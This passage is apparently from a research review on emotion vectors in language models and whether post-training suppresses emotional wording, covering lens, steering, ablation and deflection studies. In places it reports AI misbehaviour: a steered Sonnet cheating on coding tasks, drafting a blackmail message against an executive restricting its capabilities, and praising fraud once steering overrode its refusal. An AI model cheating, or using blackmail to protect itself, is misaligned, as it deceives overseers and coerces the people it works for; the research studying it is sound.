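Hollowell made a fairer comparison in a later study. For each of the six Gemma 2 models, Hollowell listed the top five tokens for twelve of the refitted emotion vectors, without normalisation. A fresh session of Claude graded the lists in random order, using a rubric written before the data existed. An emotion counted as on theme if at least two of its five tokens were related to emotion.

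| Size | On theme in base | On theme in chat-tuned | Lost after tuning | Gained after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 10 of 12 | 7 of 12 | guilty, afraid, nervous | none |
| 9B | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 | angry | inspired |
| 27B | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 | loving | calm, guilty |

In total, 29 of 36 lists were on theme in the base models and 27 of 36 in the chat-tuned ones. Tuning moved five lists off theme and three onto it. If moves in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 73% of the time.

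The drop from ten to seven at 2B is the only result that looks like a weaker direct route, and it depends partly on the rubric's pass threshold. The base model's top tokens for "guilty" were "himself", "nightmares", "him", "blames" and "blamed", and it passed because the last two counted as related. The chat-tuned model had the same tokens except that the German word "damals" ("back then") replaced "blames", so it failed with only one related token.

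Guilty, regretful and remorseful were among the emotions that tuning moved most in Gemma 2's geometry, but the readout for guilt did not worsen consistently across model sizes. It worsened at 2B. At 9B neither version passed, and both lists included the programming identifier "tagHelperRunner". At 27B the number of related tokens rose from one to three. If the movement had separated guilt from its vocabulary, the readout should have worsened at every size.

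"Calm" failed in five of the six models for a different reason. Its top tokens were generally positive words, and the rubric gave no credit for words that matched the emotion only in pleasantness.

The cosine between a vector and the output rows of the words it should promote would be a finer measure than pass or fail. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure on an unemotional task. It compares the direction that switches a model from one software tool to another with the difference between the output rows for the two tools' names. In Gemma 3 4B, the average cosine was 0.07 in the base model and 0.12 in the chat-tuned one, compared with 0.013 for random directions. Across the model pairs in the comparison, tuning raised the cosine by a factor of 1.5 to 1.9. Post-training can therefore bring a direction closer to its output words. No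 comparable measurement is available for emotion vectors, but Hollowell has released the vectors and a script for exporting the output matrices, so the calculation would take little work.

### The depth at which emotion words appear

Hollowell also tested how far into each network an emotion vector first points towards its own name. For each of the 140 emotions whose names are single tokens, Hollowell applied the logit lens with normalisation to the vector at each layer and found the rank of the emotion's own word ("happy" for the "happy" vector) among all 256,000 tokens. Hollowell counted the words as readable once their median rank was within the top 10,000, or about the top 4%. The median rank expected by chance is about 128,000.

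The base and chat-tuned 27B models, which have 46 layers each, followed nearly the same course:

| Measure | 27B base | 27B chat-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Median rank at layer 0 | 127,700 | 128,600 |
| Median rank at layer 21 | about 25,500 | about 26,000 |
| Median rank at layer 23 | about 6,300 | about 3,700 |
| First layer in the top 10,000 | 23 | 23 |
| First layer in the top 1,000 | 29 | 29 |
| First layer in the top 100 | 34 | 34 |

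The chat-tuned model's ranks were no worse than the base model's, and it did not need later layers to reach them. We would expect worse ranks or such a delay if tuning had turned emotion vectors away from their own words. At layer 23 the chat-tuned model's median was better, but this difference deserves little weight. Hollowell's earlier analysis of the same base model put the median at that layer at about 5,400, so a change of analysis alone can move it by nearly a thousand places.

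The direct route also works well at the final layer. Hollowell split the emotion words by valence and found that the median rank there was between 13 and 25 for negative words and between 18 and 42 for positive ones across all six models. Even in the chat-tuned models, the typical vector for a negative emotion ranks the emotion's name among the top 25 of 256,000 tokens. Negative words also ranked better than positive ones in every model, which is the opposite of what we would expect if tuning had specifically turned negative emotion vectors away from negative words.

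Hollowell calls the long run of unreadable layers in the 27B models a "gate". This is unrelated to gating in the sense of post-training lowering the gain. The base model has the same run, ending at the same point, so post-training cannot have created it.

The four smaller models have no such run. Their median ranks were already between 3,700 and 5,100 at layer 0 (the stream after the first layer) and never rose above 7,750. Depth alone does not explain the contrast, because the 9B models have 42 layers, almost as many as the 27B models. Training might explain it, since Google trained the 27B model from scratch and the two smaller ones by distillation, in which a model learns from the predictions of a larger one.

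Several checks suggest that the 27B pattern is not a fluke:

- Hollowell redrew the neutral dialogues used to clean the vectors 500 times, and the words became readable at layer 23 every time in both models.
- Random directions ranked near chance at all three sizes, so the good early ranks in the smaller models come from the emotion vectors themselves.
- In the earlier study of the base model, word frequency explained only about 2% to 7% of the variation in when each word became readable. Even the most common third of the words became readable only around the middle of the network.

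The pattern could still be an artefact of the lens. The early layers of the 27B models may represent an emotion word along directions that the output matrix does not pick up, so the word would look absent even though it was present in another form. The test also applies normalisation to extracted vectors, a combination that produced poor word lists in Hollowell's earlier study. Hollowell notes that the ranks therefore describe this projection, not the logits the model would produce at that layer.

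Hollowell proposes repeating the test with a tuned lens, trained separately for each model on text other than the stories. If emotion words became readable well before layer 23, the apparent gate would be an artifact of the logit lens. Whether the base and chat-tuned models still matched would matter more for the question of post-training.

### A late fade in one chat-tuned model

In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) found that emotion structure faded in the later layers of Google's Gemma-4-E4B-it but not in those of Apertus-8B-Instruct, a model of similar size. Both models are chat-tuned, so the fade in Gemma may not be due to post-training. At each layer, the researchers found the main axis along which the 171 emotion vectors varied and correlated it with human ratings of valence. This method measures the structure of the vectors, not the words they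 promote.

The two models had nearly opposite profiles. The figures below come from stories written by the Gemma model:

| Stage | Gemma-4-E4B-it (42 layers) | Apertus-8B-Instruct (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layer 16 | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| Layer 17 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Layer 21 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Layer 31 | 0.17 | 0.76 |

Gemma's correlation fell sharply between layers 16 and 17 and never rose above about 0.21 afterwards. The same drop appeared with stories written by Apertus. Each set had only nine stories per emotion, but sampling noise is unlikely to explain a sharp drop at the same layer in both sets.

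Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that Gemma's emotion vectors still contain information about valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, after the drop in correlation. The overall arrangement of the vectors stayed fairly similar throughout the network, with a similarity score of at least 0.73 between any two layers, where 1 means the same arrangement. Valence probably stopped being the largest source of variation among the vectors, which would lower the correlation even if later layers could still use valence to choose words.

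Post-training in general does not seem to cause this fade, since Apertus is also chat-tuned and its valence axis stayed strong in its later layers. Google's post-training might have caused it, but the two models also differ in architecture and training data, and the researchers did not test the base version of either. The base version of Gemma 4 could have the same drop at layer 17. Hollowell found that the first half of the network was unreadable in both the chat-tuned and base versions of Gemma 2 27B. Anyone who had examined only the chat-tuned version might have blamed post-training.

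Base Gemma 2 27B keeps a strong valence axis late in the network. The axis's correlation averaged about 0.74 in layers 35 to 40 and 0.65 in the last five layers. But Gemma 2 27B is a much larger model from an earlier generation, so we cannot infer from it what the base version of Gemma-4-E4B would do.

### What a test on real replies would need

All of these readouts start from vectors averaged over stories. A decisive lens test would instead use the residual states of a base model and its chat-tuned version during matched emotional replies. These states include everything that affects the next word: the emotion signal, any competing preference for sober language, and the magnitude of the residual stream. The lens could then show how the prediction develops across layers.

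*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) describes a test of this kind on a 28-layer model instructed not to use a particular word. The researchers took the residual stream after each layer, applied the final normalisation once and calculated the word's probability. At the last layer, this calculation must reproduce the model's real output exactly, and they checked that it did for every prompt. An extracted vector can't be checked this way because the model never produces an output from that vector alone.

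On prompts that strongly called for the forbidden word, the word's probability ended at about 0.93 without the instruction to avoid it. When the model followed the instruction, the probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell to 0.22. When the model failed, the probability kept rising and ended at 0.86. The final layers therefore determined whether the model succeeded. If post-training suppresses emotional words in a similar way, the probability of "heartbreaking" should rise and then fall in the chat-tuned model but keep rising in the base model.

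For a fair comparison, both models should process the same conversation and the same prefilled opening, ending where either an emotional or a sober word would fit next. The base model can process the conversation as a plain transcript.

At each layer, researchers would then record the activation of the "sad" vector and the difference between the logits of "heartbreaking" and "difficult". They would also need pairs of unemotional words as a control. They would use both a lens trained on the base model and one trained on the chat-tuned model, in case a lens had learned the suppression itself.

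If the direct route were weaker, the "sad" vector would make a smaller direct contribution at the same activation. If later layers were suppressing the emotional word, the advantage for "heartbreaking" would build up in both models and then shrink only in the chat-tuned one. A general preference for sober words could cause the same late drop if later layers add it, so researchers would need steering to distinguish that preference from suppression.

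## Measuring how strongly an emotion feature drives emotional words

Researchers measure how strongly an emotion vector affects a model's words, including through later layers, by changing the vector while the model runs and observing the output. Such experiments have produced clearly emotional text in several chat-tuned models. But no published study appears to have measured the effect on emotional words in both a base model and its chat-tuned version, so we don't know whether post-training weakened it.

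### Five ways to attribute a word to an emotion vector

| Method | What researchers change | What they read | Effects through later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | Nothing | The part of a word's logit that comes straight from the vector through the output matrix | Left out |
| Gradient times activation | Nothing | The slope of the logit along the vector, multiplied by the vector's activation | Included, as a straight-line estimate |
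| Ablation | They remove the vector from the residual stream | The change in the logit or text | Included, unless they remove it after the last layer |
| Activation patching | They replace an activation with one from another run or model | How far the output moves towards that of the other run | Included |
| Steering | They add a chosen amount of the vector | The change in the logit or text | Included |

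Direct logit attribution is the logit lens applied to a single contribution. In the earlier example, a vector has a direct effect of 1.5 on "heartbreaking" and later layers respond with −1.2. If the vector's activation is 2, direct logit attribution attributes 3.0 logits to it. Gradient times activation attributes 0.6, because the gradient also runs through the later layers. Gradients also take little compute, since one backward pass gives the slope at every layer and token. But they describe only very small changes, so they miss a later layer that responds only once the emotion vector's activation passes some threshold.

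Ablation measures the actual effect of removing an emotion feature, but researchers have to decide which activation value represents the absence of the emotion. Zero isn't necessarily neutral, because a model's activations share a large common component and even bland text may have a nonzero projection onto the feature's direction.

Activation patching avoids this problem by using activations that the model actually produced, but it copies everything those activations contain. Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on vignettes without such words. This made the models better at naming the vignette's emotion, whichever emotion the source text expressed, so the patch mostly carried a general signal that the text was emotional. If a patch from a sad text made "heartbreaking" more likely, researchers would also have to patch from an angry text to check whether the effect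 was specific to sadness.

Patching also works between a base model and its chat-tuned version, since they started from the same weights. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used it to study how models judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. Probes on the models' activations could usually distinguish the two, but the models' own answers often failed to, and post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two model families where Laubrock traced this change, copying activations from the middle of the network onwards transferred it between versions when the activations came from after the text, where the model processes the question, but not when they came from the text itself.

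Post-training can therefore change how a model uses information that it still represents, which is what gating proposes for emotion. The change does not always reduce that use. When Laubrock asked models whether negated statements were true, several base models answered poorly even though they represented the truth almost perfectly, and post-training fixed their answers.

### Gain as the slope of a dose-response curve

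Steering is the most natural way to measure gain, because the researcher sets the dose. Let *h* be the residual stream at some layer, *v* an emotion vector of length 1, *N* the average length of that model's residual stream at that layer, and *α* the dose:

*h*′ = *h* + *α N v*

gain = change in (logit of emotional word − logit of sober word) ÷ change in *α*, for small *α*

A dose of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as the residual stream vector. Subtracting the sober word's logit from the emotional word's logit removes any shift that affects both words equally.

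The dose has to be scaled by *N* because normalisation makes the same raw dose have less effect when the residual stream vector is longer. If post-training lengthened this vector, equal raw doses would affect all words less in the chat-tuned model, which could be mistaken for gating.

The model's natural activation then has to be in the same units. Suppose post-training doubles the stream's length and leaves the raw activation of "sad" unchanged. The scaled activation then halves while the scaled gain stays the same, so the measurements correctly show that any loss of sad words comes from the emotion making up a smaller share of the stream.

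Published steering strengths are hard to compare because researchers scale them differently. Sofroniew and colleagues use fractions of the stream's average length, as above. Laubrock uses standard deviations of the natural variation along the vector, which makes it easier to see whether a given strength is realistic. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* multiplies a strength of 8 by the root-mean-square of the stream's coordinates. In LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 3,072 coordinates, the result is about 14% of the stream's length.

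The effect of a push also depends on how many layers and tokens receive it. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* applied its 14% push at ten layers, while Jeong pushed the same model by 5% at all 28 layers. Both add up to about 1.4 stream lengths, but the first push produced the intended emotion in 91% of cases and Jeong's produced incoherent text. One likely reason is that the first push changed only the last token of the user's input. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the effect of a given strength depends strongly on how many layers receive it. A fair comparison of base and chat-tuned models has to use the same layers and token positions in both.

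Strong steering can also give misleading results. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) found that emotional intensity in instruction-tuned models rose steadily with steering strength, but the text also drifted further from its original meaning. Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet 4.5 with the "blissful" vector and asked it to describe helping someone defraud elderly people. At a strength of 0.1, the model still refused. At 0.3, it called the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity", and at 0.5 it no longer mentioned fraud. Weak steering can change the logits before it changes any words, so a slope measured from logits at low strengths is more reliable.

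### Emotion circuits in a chat-tuned Llama model

*Do LLMs "Feel"?* provides the most detailed evidence that a chat-tuned model has a working path from emotion representations to emotional text. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini write 160 neutral everyday scenarios, each with a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, which made 480 inputs without explicit emotion words. LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct then replied to each input six times, under instructions such as "Always reply in anger". Comparing the six runs on the same input cancelled out its content and left the differences between emotions.

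Next, the researchers looked for the components that produce those differences. Each neuron in a feed-forward sublayer adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by how active the neuron is. Its contribution to an emotion is therefore

contribution = neuron's activity × (neuron's output vector · emotion vector)

Attention heads don't split up so neatly, so the researchers zeroed each head in turn and measured how much the emotion's activation fell.

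Zeroing the top two or four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the emotion's activation, and zeroing up to 128 added comparatively little to the reduction. Zeroing random neurons had almost no effect.

To assemble these components into circuits, the researchers measured each sublayer's influence. They shifted one sublayer's output at a time along the emotion vector, scaled the shift to the usual size of that output, and divided the resulting change in the model's final state by the size of the shift. This ratio is a dose-response slope, but it measures change along an emotion vector rather than change in a word's logit. Each emotion's circuit had 560 neurons and heads, with a minimum number in every sublayer and more in the influential ones. Circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.06) but many heads (0.45).

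Finally, the researchers removed the emotion instruction and added to each circuit the average change that the emotion had made to its components. The added change was therefore close in size to one that the model produces by itself. GPT-4o-mini classified 99.65% of replies to new inputs as having the intended emotion. The table compares this with prompting and ordinary steering, and includes results for a second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose circuits received twice the average change.

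| Replies with the intended emotion (%) | Anger | Sadness | Happiness | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompting | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Llama, steering | 93 | 96 | 100 | 97 | 68 | 94 |
| Llama, circuits | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen, prompting | 96 | 87 | 91 | 94 | 94 | 88 |
| Qwen, steering | 1 | 5 | 93 | 0 | 93 | 4 |
| Qwen, circuits (double dose) | 18 | 57 | 87 | 41 | 95 | 100 |

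The Llama results show that post-training doesn't always cut the path from emotion representations to emotional words. They don't show whether it weakened the path, because the researchers did not test the base model. Accuracy this close to 100% would also be a poor measure of strength, since a base model with twice the gain could score about the same.

The vectors may also partly represent an instruction to sound angry. The lay summary of *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (ICML 2026) argues that differences in activation can only come from the emotion mechanism because the inputs contain no emotion words, but the instruction does name the emotion. Post-training teaches models to follow instructions, so it could strengthen the path from such an instruction to angry words while weakening the path from an ordinary anger representation in the same model. Vectors extracted from stories that never name the emotion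 would be better for testing gating.

### Steering Qwen towards negative emotions

In Qwen, ordinary steering worked for happiness and surprise but almost never for anger, sadness, fear or disgust. The researchers suggest that safety training made the model resist negative emotions. This would be a case of gating, but they did not test Qwen's base model, where steering might fail in the same way. Qwen also replied angrily in 96% of cases when told to, so safety training had not removed its ability to write angry text.

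There is some evidence that the path from anger to words is weak. Boosting the top 128 neurons per layer raised the activation of anger and happiness by similar amounts (231 and 225 on the researchers' scale), but boosting each emotion's circuit made only 18% of replies angry, compared with 87% happy. This evidence is only suggestive because the two experiments used different components and doses. It also compares two emotions in one model, rather than one emotion before and after post-training.

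The effect also depended heavily on the input. Boosting the sadness circuit produced sad replies to 96% of inputs with a negative outcome but only 32% of those with a positive one. Boosting the happiness circuit produced happy replies to 100% of inputs with a positive outcome and 60% of those with a negative one. Perhaps the boost shifts the tone equally in both cases, but a larger shift is needed when the context favours a different tone. A success rate measured at one boost strength can't distinguish this from the boost having a weaker effect in those contexts.

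The Qwen results also show why a study needs random controls. Zeroing random neurons had little effect, as in Llama. But zeroing one random attention head per layer reduced emotion activation by 129, while zeroing the top-ranked head reduced it by 62 to 153, depending on the emotion. The researchers call the effect of random interventions negligible, but this is not true of the random heads in Qwen. Removing any head seems to disturb the model enough to lower the score.

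### "He feels" and "I feel" in Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues measured changes in word probabilities, a measure closer to gain. In an appendix, they asked Sonnet 4.5 "How does he feel?", began its answer with "He feels", and steered with each of 12 emotion vectors at a strength of 0.5. Each vector made its own emotion word more likely and the others less likely. The continuations were plainly emotional. With the "sad" vector, for example, Sonnet 4.5 described him as feeling "very small and alone".

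They then asked "How do you feel?" and began the answer with "I feel". The word matching the vector again became much more likely. Most other emotion words changed little on average, though some related ones, such as "happy" and "proud" under the "loving" vector, also became more likely. But the continuations were much less emotional than those about the unnamed man. Under the "angry" vector, for example, the model wrote that it felt like it was "functioning properly right now".

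A word can become much more likely and still hardly ever appear. To use invented numbers, if "angry" had a probability of 1 in 100,000 after "I feel", steering could make it a hundred times as likely and the model would still choose it only about once in 1,000 replies. Sonnet's mild replies therefore don't necessarily mean that the path from anger to "angry" is weak when the model writes about itself. Post-training, or the many texts in which AI systems describe themselves blandly, may instead have made sober words far more likely even before steering. Running the same test on the base model would help to separate these explanations, but Sofroniew and colleagues report it only for the post-trained model.

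The log-probability of a word can't rise above zero, so it can't increase much if the word is already likely. If "sad" is a common continuation of "He feels" and a rare one of "I feel", the same increase in the logit of "sad" will produce a larger log-probability change after "I feel". A difference between two logits has no upper limit.

As a check, Sofroniew and colleagues also steered the model while asking "What just happened?" The model did not make up events like those in the stories used to derive the vectors, and it usually replied that it had no context. The vectors seem to carry emotion without much of the stories' content.

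### Removing an emotion direction

Ablation tests how much a model relies on an emotion vector in text it is already processing. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, extracted directions for happy, sad, angry and afraid from eight chat-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They calculated how often removing a direction after the last layer would change the model's top choice for the next token. Because no layers follow, this measures only the direction's direct effect on the model's output.

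Removing an emotion's direction changed the top token at between 7% and 31% of positions in stories about that emotion, depending on the model and emotion, with an average of 16% over all 32 combinations. But it also changed an average of 15% of top tokens in stories about the other three emotions, so most of the effect had little to do with the particular emotion. Dang and Ngo then corrected each direction by taking out whatever it shared with the average state in those other stories. The averages fell to 10% on the emotion's own stories and 8% on the others. A small difference is perhaps unsurprising, since most words in a sad story, such as "the" and "door", aren't specific to sadness.

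Dang and Ngo also removed the corrected direction while three of the models wrote new stories. The table gives averages for happy, sad and afraid. A strength of 1 removes the direction exactly, and higher strengths push the text the opposite way.

| Strength | Change in rate of emotion words | Change in share of stories judged to express the emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24% | −3.6 points |
| 2 | −43% | −10.8 points |
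| 3 | −60% | −19.2 points |

Emotion words disappeared much faster than the emotion the text conveyed. A study that counted only words like "grief" could therefore report heavy suppression in text that a reader would still find sad.

In all eight models, the "angry" direction mainly promoted closing quotation marks, often after a question mark or exclamation mark, because angry characters in the stories tended to shout. When Dang and Ngo removed the direction, the shouting disappeared, but the narration expressed the anger instead. In Qwen2.5-7B, angry words rose from 1.56 to 2.51 per 100 words. Before measuring this direction's gain, researchers should check which tokens it promotes in each model. If they measured the gain only on words like "furious", they could conclude that the model barely uses the direction.

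### The closest comparisons of base and chat-tuned models

Jeong's study of small models compares base and chat-tuned versions in two ways. One is a separation score, the average cosine similarity between 20 emotion vectors, where a lower score means the vectors are easier to tell apart. Jeong extracted vectors both while the models wrote stories and while they read prepared passages.

| Model | Writing, base | Writing, chat-tuned | Reading, base | Reading, chat-tuned |
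|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.633 | 0.441 | 0.668 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.531 | 0.493 | 0.630 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.597 | 0.601 |

Post-training clearly improved separation during writing in Llama 3.2 3B and made almost no difference in Mistral 7B. Jeong concludes that post-training can amplify emotion activation while a model writes. But the separation score uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so it can't show amplification. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that base models, as Jeong points out, often fail to follow an instruction to write a sad story. If a base model's sad and happy stories are alike, its sad and happy vectors will be too. The score also doesn't measure how strongly the vectors affect words.

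Jeong's steering experiment is closer to a test of gain. Jeong steered base and chat-tuned models with doses scaled to the length of the stream and measured how far the target emotion's activation rose. The average rise was 1.33 times as large in the chat-tuned Llama 3.2 3B as in its base model, 1.21 times as large in Gemma 2 2B, and almost the same in Qwen 2.5 1.5B (1.01). None of the three pairs showed the weaker response after post-training that gating might seem to predict.

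However, these ratios measure only the activation, so they don't test gating. They may not show greater sensitivity either, because Jeong scaled the dose by the stream's length but left the resulting activation in raw units. If post-training made Llama's stream a third longer, both the dose and the rise in activation would be a third larger, even if nothing else changed. An outside emotion classifier detected the expected shift in the steered text in 37 of 40 cases, but Jeong reports this result only for all the models together.

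Sofroniew and colleagues tested how steering affects the output of both versions of Sonnet 4.5, but they measured choices between activities rather than emotional words. Emotion vectors influenced the two models' preferences in much the same pattern. The researchers conclude that pretraining largely establishes the link between emotion and preference.

This is good evidence that the link survives post-training, but the comparison uses correlations, which don't measure the link's strength. Halving the effect of every vector would leave the correlation unchanged. The base model also had weaker preferences, meaning that its logits for options A and B were closer together, so the researchers scored its choices only as wins and losses. This scoring discards the size of the logit difference, which is needed to measure gain.

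### A matched test of gating

A direct test would measure the dose-response slope for the same emotion and the same prompts in both models:

1. Give both models the same conversation and prefilled opening, as in the lens test described earlier.
2. Extract the emotion vector separately from each model, by the same method and at the same layer, and record its natural activation as a fraction of the stream's length.
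3. Add small positive and negative doses, also as fractions of the stream's length, at the same layer and token in both models.
4. Record the logit difference for several pairs of emotional and sober words, and fit a slope for each model.
5. Repeat the process with random vectors and with vectors for unemotional concepts.

The candidate words need to be plausible in both models. Laubrock excluded comparisons in which a model assigned the two possible answers less than 30% of its probability. A test with open-ended replies could use a lower threshold, but it would still need some threshold, because a base model might continue the transcript in an entirely different way.

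Random vectors show how much the logits move in response to any disturbance of the same size. Laubrock's steering experiments, which are a good template, used 50 random directions drawn from the main directions along which activations vary, plus 50 differences between average activations for randomly divided groups of texts. Drawing from natural variation makes the control stricter, because a vector picked at random from thousands of dimensions would mostly point in directions that the model hardly uses. In at least the base model, an emotion vector's slope should fall well outside the range of the random vectors' slopes, because otherwise there is no measurable path for post-training to weaken.

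Measuring gain for unemotional concepts as well shows whether a change in gain is specific to emotion. Laubrock asked models whether texts were AI-written, after telling them that either 20% or 80% were. An ideal judge would shift its log-odds by 2.77 between the two prompts. Base models shifted by less than this, and most post-trained models by more. Post-training can therefore make answers more sensitive to unemotional information, and a general rise in gain could hide a drop specific to emotion.

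The number to report would be

relative gain = (emotion slope after ÷ emotion slope before) ÷ (control slope after ÷ control slope before)

where "before" means the base model and "after" the chat-tuned one. Suppose the slope for "sad" falls from 30 to 12, and the average slope for unemotional concepts, measured on their own words, falls from 20 to 16. Sadness has kept 40% of its gain and the controls 80%, so the relative gain is 0.5. With similar natural activation in both models, this would be strong evidence of gating. A relative gain near 1 would count against it, even if the chat-tuned model's replies were much more sober.

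No published study appears to have run this test for emotion. Hardware is not much of an obstacle, since Jeong steered base and chat-tuned models of up to 3 billion parameters on a single consumer graphics card.

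## Emotions that are represented but held back in the text

A chat-tuned model could write calm replies even if post-training had not weakened the path from anger representations to angry words. Pretraining text is full of people who hide their feelings, so a model can learn to represent a character who has reason to be angry but doesn't show it, and write calm dialogue for them. Sofroniew and colleagues found such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and named them emotion deflection vectors. In a separate experiment, they steered Sonnet with the ordinary "desperate" vector, and it cheated far more often on coding tasks, sometimes with no visible change in tone. They report both experiments only for the post-trained model, so the results can't show whether post-training caused the mismatch between representation and text.

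### Searching for a lasting hidden emotion

Ordinary emotion vectors are mostly local, meaning that they represent the emotion relevant to the words coming next. When Sonnet tells a story, for example, they represent the characters' emotions. To represent a character who feels one thing and says another, the model might need a different kind of representation that stays active whatever the character is saying.

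To look for one, Sofroniew and colleagues assembled transcripts in which a preamble states how one speaker feels, covering 15 emotions and five kinds of situation. They trained a single classifier to identify the stated emotion from Sonnet's activations on that speaker's turns, then tested it on a held-out 10% of the transcripts, where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
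|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides it and displays a different one | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story whose characters feel something else | 76.0% |
| Discusses another person's emotion | 82.6% |

The classifier may have reached 76.0% on hidden emotions partly by relying on wording, so this result is limited evidence that Sonnet keeps track of what a speaker really feels. A language model wrote the hidden-emotion dialogues and was given both emotions. Although it was instructed to leave no hints, it may have made concealed anger sound different from concealed grief. This is less likely to have affected the neutral-topic transcripts, because the researchers attached a new preamble to unemotional dialogue. Accuracy there was only 38.6%, still almost six times chance.

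The classifier then failed on ordinary text. When the researchers ran it over a large collection of natural documents, its activations were very low, and the passages that activated it most contained little discernible emotion. A classifier for lasting emotion should have activated on passages about people in emotional situations. The researchers suspect it had learned quirks of the synthetic transcripts instead.

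This failure made them doubt that Sonnet represents a character's emotional state at every token, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. The model could represent the state nonlinearly, or it could store the information at earlier tokens, such as those of the preamble, and retrieve it through attention when needed. If the model does the latter, later layers might have no constant anger signal to suppress during a calm sentence.

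### Vectors for emotions that a speaker does not show

The deflection vectors come from dialogues in which a speaker hides one emotion behind another. In one, Cameron has again missed out on a promotion and is privately desperate, partly because of mounting medical bills. When a colleague asks about the promotion, Cameron praises the man who got the job and talks about focusing on current projects.

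Sofroniew and colleagues paired each of the 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion, with 100 dialogues per pair (21,000 in total). They extracted a vector for each hidden emotion the same way as the ordinary emotion vectors, except that they averaged Sonnet's activations over all of the speaker's tokens. Each hidden emotion appears equally often with all 14 displayed emotions, so no single displayed emotion should dominate its vector.

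In natural documents, the vectors from this procedure mostly activated where the situation implied an emotion that the speaker did not express, although the procedure could have produced vectors for private feelings instead. The anger vector activated when people said they were not angry or that it was okay. The desperation vector activated when a character insisted it was "just family stuff" after a friend asked if something was wrong. The vectors for positive emotions were harder to interpret, perhaps because people have fewer reasons to hide joy.

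A deflection vector has very little in common with the ordinary vector for the same emotion. Anger deflection is closer to the ordinary vectors for "docile" and "hurt", emotions people may show in place of anger. To check whether the deflection vectors were just mixtures of displayed emotions, the researchers removed from them the directions that accounted for 99% of the variance among the ordinary vectors. Each deflection vector kept about 80% of its length and still responded to unexpressed emotion.

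The deflection vectors for negative emotions, however, promote words for the emotion the speaker is hiding when viewed through the logit lens. This makes sense, since a speaker who says "I'm not desperate" has to use the word "desperate". But it makes suppression hard to measure by vocabulary. A vector that makes "angry" more likely may be producing an angry sentence or a denial of anger, and neither the logit lens nor a count of emotion words distinguishes the two.

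### Calm replies to insults

Deflection might explain why a chat-tuned model stays calm when a user insults it. Sofroniew and colleagues tested Sonnet on eight prompts in which a user describes an injustice, such as a scammer taking a grandmother's life savings, and nine in which the user attacks the model, for instance by calling it useless.

Sonnet responded to the injustices with open negative emotion, and the anger deflection vector stayed inactive. It typically answered the attacks very calmly, and during those replies the deflection vector was active but the ordinary anger vector was not. Calm and neutral prompts did not activate the deflection vector after the researchers removed its overlap with ordinary emotions.

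This pattern differs from gating, in which the ordinary anger vector would be active but have little effect on the model's words. A researcher who used only the ordinary probe would find low anger and might conclude that the model no longer represents the insult as a reason for anger. The matched steering test would not reveal the deflection either, because a model trained to portray an assistant who deflects anger could still respond to the ordinary anger vector with as large a rise in the logits of angry words as the base model.

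Nobody appears to have tested whether post-training causes this deflection. The comparison of base and post-trained Sonnet used the ordinary emotion vectors. A natural next step would be to apply the deflection vectors to both models on the same insults. The base model may well deflect too, since its training text includes many polite replies from customer service agents.

It is also not certain what the deflection vectors represent. They activated on some strongly positive prompts, such as users thanking or praising the model. The researchers could not explain this and suspect a remaining confound.

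Another possible confound is the user's anger. Sonnet has separate vectors for the emotions of the person it is talking to. The vector for an angry conversation partner is most similar to the vectors for a speaker who is sorry (0.355), guilty (0.338) or docile (0.332). Anger deflection also resembles "docile", so it may partly represent how people talk to someone who is angry with them. Comparing the deflection vectors directly with the vectors for the other person's emotions would help settle this.

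The evidence from longer transcripts is mixed. In one test, Sonnet played an email assistant and discovered that the executive responsible for restricting its capabilities was having an affair. The ordinary anger vector activated on the executive's heated emails. When the model drafted a blackmail message in measured, professional language, the anger deflection vector activated instead. This fits the idea that the deflection vector represents an emotion that the situation implies but the text doesn't express.

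The "desperate deflection" vector is less convincing. It activated while the model worked on programming and word puzzles, including one that required adding up the letter values of words like "bloom" and "blown". The model struggled with some of these problems, but hidden desperation seems an unlikely explanation. The vector may represent something broader, such as persisting with a difficult task in an even tone.

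### Steering a speaker into denial

Steering shows that the deflection vectors affect the text. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote short scenes in which David has a strong negative emotion and his friend Alice, who knows about it, offers to help. They compared adding the deflection vector with subtracting the ordinary vector for the same emotion.

In one scene, David's grandmother has died. Without steering, he tells Alice that he feels lost without her. Adding the sadness deflection vector makes him say he is fine and just needs to be alone. Subtracting the ordinary sadness vector makes him say he is glad to see Alice and really excited. Both interventions remove the open grief, but only the deflection vector makes David sound as though he is avoiding the subject.

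The results for fear and desperation were similar, and David flatly denied both. For anger, he said he was hurt and had thought his marriage was good, which replaces one negative emotion with another rather than denying anything. These are single examples, and the researchers give no figures for how often each kind of reply occurred.

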